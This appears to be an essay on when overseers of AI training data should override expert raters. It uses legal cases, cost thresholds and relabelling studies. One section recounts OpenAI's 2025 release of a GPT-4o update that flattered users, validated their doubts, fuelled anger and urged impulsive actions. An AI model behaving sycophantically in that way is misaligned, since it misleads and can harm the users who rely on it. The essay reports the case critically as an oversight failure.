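English judges face a similar problem in negligence cases, where they must decide whether a doctor's treatment was acceptable without being doctors themselves. The leading rule comes from the case of John Bolam, who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. The hospital had given him no muscle relaxant, and doctors disagreed about whether to use one. At the trial in 1957, the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

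Under this rule, a doctor could seemingly escape liability by finding a few respectable colleagues who would have done the same. The House of Lords addressed that problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing problems. A nurse called a senior doctor about two attacks of breathlessness, but no doctor came, and Patrick later stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that a doctor should have attended. But the senior doctor said she wouldn't have put a tube in his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether that decision would have been negligent. Five experts said any competent doctor would have inserted a tube, and three said it would have been reasonable not to.

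In *Bolitho*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that judges may reject a body of professional opinion if it is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis". The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He added that judges would very seldom be right to reject the views of competent medical experts. The doctor's side won, since inserting the tube was itself risky and Patrick had seemed well between attacks. The trial judge had found the argument against the doctor's experts appealing as a layman, but he refused to substitute his own view for theirs. An overseer who follows *Bolitho* therefore can't reject a consensus just because they find it unconvincing.

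Judges have occasionally rejected even a nearly universal practice. Lord Browne-Wilkinson relied on a Hong Kong case in which property buyers' solicitors routinely handed over the purchase money in exchange for a promise that the documents would follow. Someone with no special knowledge of property law could have seen the danger, and one seller's solicitor did disappear with the money. In 1984, the Privy Council held that the practice was negligent because the risk was obvious and the buyers' solicitors could easily have avoided it.

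Rachael Mulheron's *Trumping Bolam* (2010) analyses the grounds on which courts have rejected medical opinion. Several of these closely resemble grounds for rejecting the judgments of expert raters.

| Ground for rejecting the opinion | Counterpart in a panel of raters |
|---|---|
| It overlooks a clear precaution | Physicians approve a drug recommendation that doesn't ask about pregnancy |
| It doesn't weigh risks against benefits | Lawyers reward every added warning, without considering users who will abandon a valid claim |
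| It is internally inconsistent | Toxicologists call a dose harmless but describe it as above the toxic limit |
| It doesn't fit the facts of the case | Engineers praise a safety check that the answer doesn't contain |

An overseer can sometimes act on weaker grounds than a judge. Rejecting the expert opinion in *Bolitho* would have meant finding the doctor negligent, whereas an overseer who asks a panel to reconsider a label accuses nobody of wrongdoing. But judges hear experts explain themselves at length under cross-examination, so an overseer who has only a label and one sentence of explanation should be slower than a judge to conclude that the experts have no defensible reason.

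### Daubert and Helling v. Carey

American judges also examine expert opinion when deciding what evidence a jury may hear. Under the 1923 *Frye* ruling, they asked whether the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess its reliability themselves. General acceptance became one of four indicators, alongside whether a claim can be tested, whether a peer-reviewed journal has published it, and how often the method errs.

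*Daubert* suggests that overseers can usefully ask how often any panel has been wrong on items with known answers. But the ruling doesn't guarantee consistent decisions. *Inconsistency in Evidentiary Standards for Medical Testimony* (Kassirer and Cecil, 2002) reports that closer scrutiny by judges produced inconsistent results.

*Daubert* arose from lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that parents blamed for birth defects. From the mid-1980s, scientists increasingly agreed that studies of human patients were the best evidence and that these studies showed no such effect. Courts relied on that consensus to rule against the parents. Miller argues that this was unjustified because the consensus didn't meet his conditions. Experts disagreed about whether studies of patients should outweigh animal and laboratory studies, some of which pointed the other way, and the courts had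 helped to settle that dispute.

The drug's later history suggests that the scientists were right anyway. Schachtman Law's *Diclegis and Vacuous Philosophy of Science*, a blog post responding to Miller, recounts that the manufacturer withdrew Bendectin voluntarily. In 2013, US regulators approved Diclegis, which contains the same two active ingredients. Miller doesn't claim that such a consensus must be false, but an overseer who treated his conditions as grounds for rejection would probably have discarded a correct answer.

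*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a more direct example of judges overruling a profession. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors didn't test for until she was 32. Experts on both sides agreed that doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still held the doctors negligent, reasoning that the pressure test was simple, cheap and harmless, and that blindness was a grave injury.

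Critics replied that the court had ignored the consequences of false alarms. Suppose doctors test a million people under 40, of whom 40 have glaucoma, and the test correctly flags 36 of them but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. Almost 30,000 people without glaucoma would then need further examination. These error rates are invented, and preventing 36 people from going blind might justify all that work. But deciding whether to require the test means weighing that benefit against the follow-up examinations as well as the price of the first test. The state legislature tried to restore the professional standard in 1975, but the court later interpreted its law narrowly.

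The judges in *Bolitho* asked whether the experts had weighed the risks and benefits, whereas the judges in *Helling* did the weighing themselves. An overseer can more easily justify the *Bolitho* approach. If physicians say they never considered an easy precaution, the overseer can ask them to consider it. If they considered and rejected it because of false alarms, the overseer would need much better evidence to insist on it.

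### When experts agree that an answer is harmful or unkind

Suppose psychologists agree that a chatbot was wrong to tell a user recovering from an eating disorder how many calories a run burns. Their verdict combines a prediction that the answer could cause a relapse, a view of how bad a relapse would be compared with withholding the information, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Their training gives them special knowledge of how likely a relapse is, but less authority over how much risk the developer or the user should accept.

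These parts are hard to separate completely. Miller describes the philosopher Heather Douglas's analysis of four studies that used the same slides of rat livers to test whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer. The studies classified some slides differently and reached different results. Douglas argues that values should affect the classification of borderline slides but not clear ones. A society more worried about cancer than about excessive regulation should count a borderline slide as diseased. Similarly, two panels could agree about the likely effects of the calorie answer but label it differently because one tolerates more risk.

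Whether experts could all be mistaken in judging an answer "unkind" depends on what moral judgments are. If moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, a whole profession could be wrong about them. If "unkind" means roughly what an informed and impartial person would object to, the experts are wrong whenever such a person wouldn't object. If moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts, "mistaken" may be the wrong word, but attitudes can still conflict with each other or rest on false beliefs.

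An overseer can have grounds for rejection without settling that debate, because incoherent judgments are suspect on all three views. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. If ethicists call an answer acceptable only when they read it after a worse one, the overseer has grounds to ask them again.

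Experts' ignorance of relevant facts is another ground for overruling them. American psychiatry classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. In a 1957 study, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave experts the personality-test results of 30 gay and 30 straight men, and the experts couldn't tell which were which. The classification also reflected moral attitudes, but this evidence challenged the factual belief that gay men were generally less well adjusted. If raters call a reply to bereaved people unkind, the overseer can similarly ask bereaved people whether it hurts them.

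An unfair procedure can also discredit a value judgment. Raters might have a financial interest in the answer, or the panel might exclude the people the decision affects most. In the bereavement example, a panel of only therapists could leave out the people who will read the reply.

A fourth ground applies when experts answer a question that isn't theirs to decide. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped letting accepted medical practice determine what doctors must tell patients about risk (the *Bolam* rule). Nadine Montgomery's doctor hadn't warned her of a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth, and other doctors defended that decision. The court held that doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, because the choice depends on the patient's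 values as well as on medicine.

A well-informed, coherent and fairly chosen panel could still agree on a judgment the overseer finds repugnant, such as that mocking disabled people is harmless fun. The overseer may refuse to train a model on it, since the developer is responsible for what it releases. But the overseer has found no error in the panel's reasoning, and should therefore record the refusal as a policy choice rather than a correction. Otherwise the records could list any value judgment the developer dislikes as an expert mistake.

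### OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o despite doubts from some of its own testers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company started to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's formal tests had looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experienced model designers who tried it by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, these testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

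Journalists' accounts differ on how specific the warning was. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the version felt off. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises the New York Times' reporting as saying that the team found the model too "sycophantic". If The Decoder's summary is right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning that it could have tested. None of these accounts shows that the testers were unanimous, and OpenAI attributes the doubts only to "some" of them, so the case is an example of overruling expert doubts rather than an expert consensus.

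OpenAI let users' preferences outweigh the testers' judgment without having found a fault in that judgment. Users may like being agreed with, and the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. An overseer who demanded a clear reason from the testers might have made the same mistake, because "it feels off" gives little to analyse. OpenAI could have delayed the release and asked the testers for examples of replies that bothered them. It has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

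One failure can't show how much weight testers' vague doubts deserve in general. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and an overseer would also need to know how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

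## Choosing whether to accept, recheck, relabel or discard

An overseer who doubts a consensus label can accept it anyway, pay for another review, replace it or discard the item. The best choice depends on how likely the label is to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that an agreed label is wrong. Using a wrong label costs $E$, and discarding a right one costs $D$, perhaps the price of a replacement. A review costs $R$ and leaves a share $e$ of labels wrong, because reviewers make mistakes too. The expected losses are

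$$L_{\text{accept}}=pE,\qquad L_{\text{discard}}=(1-p)D,\qquad L_{\text{review}}=R+eE.$$

Accepting gives the smallest loss only while $p$ is below both $D/(D+E)$ and $R/E+e$. Above the first threshold, discarding gives a smaller loss than accepting, and above the second, a review does.

Suppose that a wrong label costs £400, discarding a right one costs £60 and a review costs £20, and that 2% of labels are still wrong after review. Accepting a label is then cheapest if its chance of being wrong is below 7%, reviewing it is cheapest between 7% and 53%, and discarding it is cheapest above 53%. If review is impossible, the overseer should discard any label with more than a 13% chance of being wrong.

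The overseer doesn't need to know $p$ exactly, only which side of the threshold it falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule, a 1970 rule for when a classifier should refuse to answer. With the costs above, the overseer accepts a label whether its chance of being wrong is 1% or 5%.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, but the thresholds they choose by instinct often differ from the ones it gives. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 28 health workers in Rwanda put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at a 52.5% probability of disease. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment gave 3–12%. Among 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh,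 the instinctive threshold was 25% and the calculated one 2–6%. Clinicians may set higher thresholds because they mind causing a death more than failing to prevent one. An overseer might similarly mind throwing away experts' sound work more than passing on their mistakes. Writing down the three costs exposes that preference, though it doesn't settle what the costs should be.

### What a flag changes

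Suppose 5% of 1,000 agreed labels are wrong, and a check for contradictions or bad reasons flags 60% of the wrong labels and 8% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 | 76 | 28% |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 874 | 2.2% |

A flag raises the probability that a label is wrong more than fivefold, but a flagged label is still probably right. With the costs above, the expected cost of a flagged label is £113 if the overseer accepts it, £43 if they discard it and £28 if they review it. The overseer should review the flagged labels and accept the rest.

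Discarding a flagged label without review becomes cheaper when errors are so costly that the overseer can't rely on the review. If a wrong label about a drug dose costs £2,000, the reviewers' own 2% error rate adds an average of £40 to the cost of each review. Reviewing a flagged label then costs £60, while discarding it still costs £43. Discarding also becomes cheaper when reviews are slow or expensive. In the original example, this happens once a review costs more than £35.

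If 20% of the agreed labels are wrong, the same check flags 120 wrong labels and 64 sound ones, so a flagged label is wrong 65% of the time. At the original costs, the overseer should discard it. An unflagged label is now wrong 10% of the time, often enough to justify a review. The overseer therefore can't tell what to do with a flagged label without first estimating the overall error rate from a random sample.

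The overall error rate also determines whether the check is worth running. Pauker and Kassirer, who introduced the treatment threshold, derived two more thresholds for deciding whether to test a patient before choosing treatment. If accepting and discarding are the only options in this example, those thresholds are 2% and 26%, and the check can change the decision only if the share of agreed labels that are wrong falls between them. Below 2%, even flagged labels are safe enough to keep, while above 26%, even unflagged labels are too risky to accept.

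All these figures hold only if the reviewers can see the error. If they share the panel's bias and leave 25% of the flagged labels wrong, a review costs £120, more than accepting the label without review.

### Planning reviews when raters may share a bias

*JABER* proposes a method for choosing one review after another when the reviewers, human or AI, might share a bias. It starts with a yes-or-no label and has five choices:

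- *Accept* the current label and stop.
- *Inspect* it by asking another reviewer whether it is right, without changing it.
- *Relabel* the item by getting a new label, which replaces the current one if they differ.
- *Arbitrate* by paying a more reliable source for a final decision.
- Leave the item *unresolved*, with no label.

The method jointly estimates whether the current label is right and whether a bias is active. In the simplest case, a reviewer supports the label with probability $\sigma(w+bd)$ if the label is right and $\sigma(-w+bd)$ if it is wrong. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $w$ is how well the reviewer can tell right from wrong, and $d$ is how strongly the bias favours the label. $b$ is 1 if the bias is active and 0 if it isn't. With $w=1$ and $d=2$, the probabilities of support are as follows.

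| | Bias inactive | Bias active |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | 73% | 95% |
| **Label is wrong** | 27% | 73% |

An ordinary method ignores the second column. It multiplies the odds in the label's favour by about 2.7 for each supporting inspection and divides them by the same amount for each opposing one. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, 73% of inspections still support the label. Starting from even odds, after 20 inspections the ordinary method will typically assign a probability of about 99.99% to the wrong label. *JABER* proves that this probability approaches 100% as inspections accumulate whenever the bias is stronger than the reviewers' ability to tell right from wrong ($d>w$).

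The joint method avoids false certainty but can't always determine whether a label is right. In the table, a right label without the bias and a wrong label with it both get 73% support, so no number of inspections can distinguish them. Suppose the overseer starts with a 70% probability that the label is right and a 25% probability that the bias is active, with the two independent. A right label without the bias is then seven times as likely as a wrong label with it (0.7 × 0.75 against 0.3 × 0.25), and inspections don't change that ratio. If the label is in fact wrong because of the bias, the probability the method assigns to its being right settles at 87.5%. That is still too high, but the overseer can see from the method that another inspection won't help.

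A new label can help if the bias affects it differently. Suppose that for relabelling $w$ is 1.2 and $d$ is 0.8. The new label then agrees with the current one 77% of the time if the current label is right and the bias is absent, but only 40% of the time if the current label is wrong and the bias is present, so disagreement is informative. If $d$ were 2.4, both figures would be 77% and the new label would be as useless as another inspection. Relabelling therefore doesn't help if the new rater follows the same outdated rule.

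Asking the same experts again can catch slips of attention, but the toxicologists with the outdated rule would repeat their mistake each time. The usual case for asking again assumes that errors are independent. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that domain experts' errors are typically rare and independent, so sending selected items back to the same annotator can give much the same benefit as hiring several. It acknowledges that real errors can be correlated.

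The method has to estimate jointly whether the label is right and whether the bias is active, because separate estimates can hide what to do next. *JABER* gives two cases in which each has a 50% chance. In the first, the label is probably either right without the bias or wrong with it, and relabelling is the best first step. In the second, it is probably either right with the bias or wrong without it. Reviewers would support those at very different rates (95% and 27% in the table), so a cheap inspection is best.

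### How well the method works

The first tests used simulated judgments. Across 25 settings with a high penalty for errors, the joint method's total loss was on average 4.65% lower than that of a version that tracked the label and the bias separately. In another comparison, planning several steps ahead reduced the loss by 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead. When the penalty for errors was low, the method often accepted more wrong labels than the other methods did because it spent less on reviews. The tests were tilted in the method's favour because the simulated reviewers mostly behaved as its formulas assume, but it kept a small advantage when they didn't.

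The second test used 40 factual claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The researchers gave 32 claims a correct starting label and eight a wrong one. The reviewers were AI models, and those that inspected and relabelled also received a background account that could be misleading. The arbitrator, another model, looked up its own evidence and did not see this account. The loss below combines the models' fees with a penalty for each wrong final label.

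| Method | Wrong labels (of 40) | Loss per claim (thousandths of a yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| *JABER* | 0 | 0.88 |
| Best sequence of checks fixed in advance | 0 | 0.88 |
| Label and bias tracked separately | 0 | 0.91 |
| Planning one step ahead | 0 | 1.07 |
| Ignoring the bias | 1 | 2.05 |
| Always arbitrate | 0 | 2.64 |
| Always accept | 8 | 11.74 |

One claim stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937, and its starting label, "refuted", was correct. The background account incorrectly gave the date as September 22. An inspection and a relabeling both relied on that account, so the label changed to "supported". The method estimated a 76% chance that the new label was right but still sent the claim to arbitration, which restored the correct label.

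The method's advantage over ignoring the bias comes from a single claim, so it could easily be chance. The method also did no better than a fixed sequence of checks, which would be much simpler to run. With lighter penalties, its loss was 19% higher than that of the version with separate estimates.

In other data, the quality of the available evidence mattered more than the planning. On one set of comparisons between responses, AI reviewers supported 68.5% of wrong choices and 68.8% of right ones, so further inspection wasted money. On health questions, a model that received a passage known to support the correct answer produced new labels with 92.5% accuracy. Relabelling immediately was then the best choice at nearly every price tested.

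The method requires advance estimates of how accurate each kind of review is and how strongly each suspected bias affects it. For FEVER, the researchers based these estimates on 16 claims with known answers. Mistakes in the estimates can be costly. In another test, on health questions, the method used too low an estimate of the accuracy of fresh labels (73% instead of 80%) and left every item unresolved, even at prices where relabelling would have been cheaper.

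It also assumes that the overseer has a more reliable arbitrator, and in the FEVER test it assumed that the bias didn't affect that arbitrator at all. For a panel of leading physicians, there may be no one more reliable to ask. *JABER* reports that a third expert agreed with two others on 75 of 76 science and engineering items, and cites this as support for the third expert's reliability. But the reference answer was the one the first two had agreed on, so three experts with the same mistaken belief would have scored just as well.

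### Which further evidence to buy

| Further evidence | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More raters of the same kind | Slips and oversights | Anything their training teaches them |
| Blind relabelling | Deference to an earlier label | Beliefs the raters share |
| Raters from another discipline | Habits peculiar to one profession | Faults in the material both groups see |
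| A measured outcome | Shared errors about what it measures | Whatever the measurement leaves out |
| A formal check | Errors in arithmetic, code or logic | Wrong premises or a badly written test |

Adding more raters of the same kind is worthwhile when the original raters probably overlooked something. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. Second readers, who couldn't see the first decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The second reading caught real misses but also raised many false alarms, and it couldn't catch cancers that both readers overlooked.

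Hiding the first decision from a reviewer matters because experts defer to each other. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the mammograms of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% if they could. When the first reader saw no problem, hiding the decision made almost no difference. The study wasn't randomised, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind, so differences between screening centres may explain part of the gap. Still, an overseer who shows a reviewer the panel's verdict should expect the reviewer to agree sometimes out of deference, which adds no evidence that the verdict is right.

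Raters from another profession add little if they look at the same inadequate material. In *Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway*, an ophthalmologist and a grader trained as a nurse or optometrist examined photographs for swelling of the central retina. They gave the same grade in 292 of 300 cases, with a kappa of 0.91. A scan that measures the retina's thickness showed swelling in 37 people, only 70% of whom had been identified from the photographs. The agreement between the two professions couldn't reveal the missed cases, because the limitation was in the photographs.

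A measurement can also reveal that every expert is using a misleading rule. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) compared three retina specialists' readings of photographs with optical coherence tomography scans. Each specialist found 82–85% of the cases but correctly cleared only 45–50% of the healthy eyes. Like many screening programmes, they relied on fatty deposits as a sign of swelling, but the deposits often appear without it. A model trained on labels from the scans found 85% of the cases and correctly cleared 80% of the healthy eyes, so the photographs contained information that the specialists' rule left out. A fourth specialist using the same rule would probably have repeated the false alarms.

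An AI model is another kind of rater whose errors may differ from the experts'. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models that are now old. Replacing one physician in a group with the best or second-best model improved accuracy, partly because people and models seldom made the same mistake. In 17 of the 40 cases in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, most intermediate and most senior physicians gave the wrong diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 13 of those 17 correctly. The model was also more accurate than the physicians, so the difference in their errors doesn't fully explain its value. It was wrong in the other four cases too, and there agreement between model and physicians would have given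 false reassurance.

Formal checks, such as recalculating a dose or running a program, don't depend on the rater's training, but someone has to specify them correctly. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 benchmark tasks and flagged major problems in 25.7%. Some of these problems were in the automatic checks, such as tests that reject a working program because its output lacks a final line break. The auditing agent also makes mistakes. People reviewed 11 of its findings by hand and fully confirmed eight.

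### How discarding distorts the remaining data

Discarded labels are rarely a random sample. Suppose 10% of the items in a medical dataset concern pregnant patients, and a check removes 40% of those items but only 5% of the others. Cases involving pregnancy would then make up 6.6% of the data, leaving the model with fewer examples from an area where mistakes may be especially harmful. Relabelling would keep those items. Giving more weight to the remaining pregnancy cases would restore their share of the data, but it would not replace the kinds of case that the check removed.

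*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) measured a distortion of this sort in about 155,000 human preference pairs. People had preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of the full set. When an automatic method kept only the 10% of pairs it rated most useful, that figure rose to 80.6%. Two other methods gave 57.2% and 45.3%. When the methods kept 90% of the pairs, all three figures stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. These results suggest that an overseer who discards much of a dataset should compare the data before and after, though they don't show that the shift harmed the trained models.

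Keeping only the labels on which raters agree can also remove the difficult cases a model needs. *RA-DPO* (2026) trained models to detect sexism, using texts labelled by six annotators. With a small training set, choosing the examples with the most reliable labels did worse than choosing at random. When the researchers kept the original mix of unanimous and divided cases and chose the most reliable examples within each level of agreement, the results were no worse than with random selection, but no better.

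Filters can also exclude the language of particular groups. A dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it wasn't "perfect English". If experts wrongly mark answers in these vernaculars as unclear and the overseer discards the disputed ones, the remaining labels may look cleaner but cover fewer of the model's users.

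Discarding items from a benchmark changes its scores. Removing the tasks that the automated audit flagged raised average performance by 9.9% and 9.6% on two software benchmarks and changed the ranking of models. If some of those tasks were sound but difficult, part of the increase came from making the test easier. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) recommends repairing items, which keeps the range of topics intact, and retesting every model. But repairs need checking too. In an experiment the paper cites, a language model rewrote faulty questions and introduced new faults into 56–68% of them.

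Overseers can at least report what they removed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept only questions about responsibility and blame on which two experts agreed, then published the counts and label frequencies from before and after this filtering. It states that the remaining questions represent only the cases on which the experts agreed. Conclusions drawn from selected items may not extend to the rest. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) found a pattern in people's disagreements about sentences in a dataset restricted to contested items, but the pattern disappeared in unselected data.

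### Fixing the rule in advance

An overseer who sees which labels each rule removes can choose the rule that gives the result they want, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose ten rules look reasonable, and each changes a model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. If the changes are independent, choosing the rule that gives the highest score will raise it by about 1.5 points on average, even if none of the rules improves the labels.

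Psychologists face the same temptation when they exclude extreme measurements. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* shows that excluding them separately within each experimental group produces too many false findings. An overseer who compared two models and removed suspicious questions separately for each would make a similar mistake. But Karch (2023) shows that even removing outliers without regard to the hypothesis biases estimates and almost always invalidates confidence intervals. Fixing the rule in advance therefore stops the overseer from tailoring it to the result, but doesn't prevent the distortions described above.

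The rule should cover unclear cases, such as split panels, as well as thresholds. In the audit of the bioengineering benchmark *BioEVAL*, the researchers decided in advance that a question would stay if it had fewer than three votes and no objection, and would go back for revision if the panel was split. Where reviewers agreed that a question needed changing, they removed it only if more votes favoured removal than revision. The reviewers belonged to the consortium that had written the questions. The rule couldn't make them independent, but it limited their freedom to drop inconvenient questions.

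A rule fixed in advance can still turn out to be bad, for example if it removes nearly every item about pregnancy. The overseer shouldn't keep such a rule just because it was chosen first. They can write a new one, test it on labels that played no part in the change, and report the model's results under both rules.
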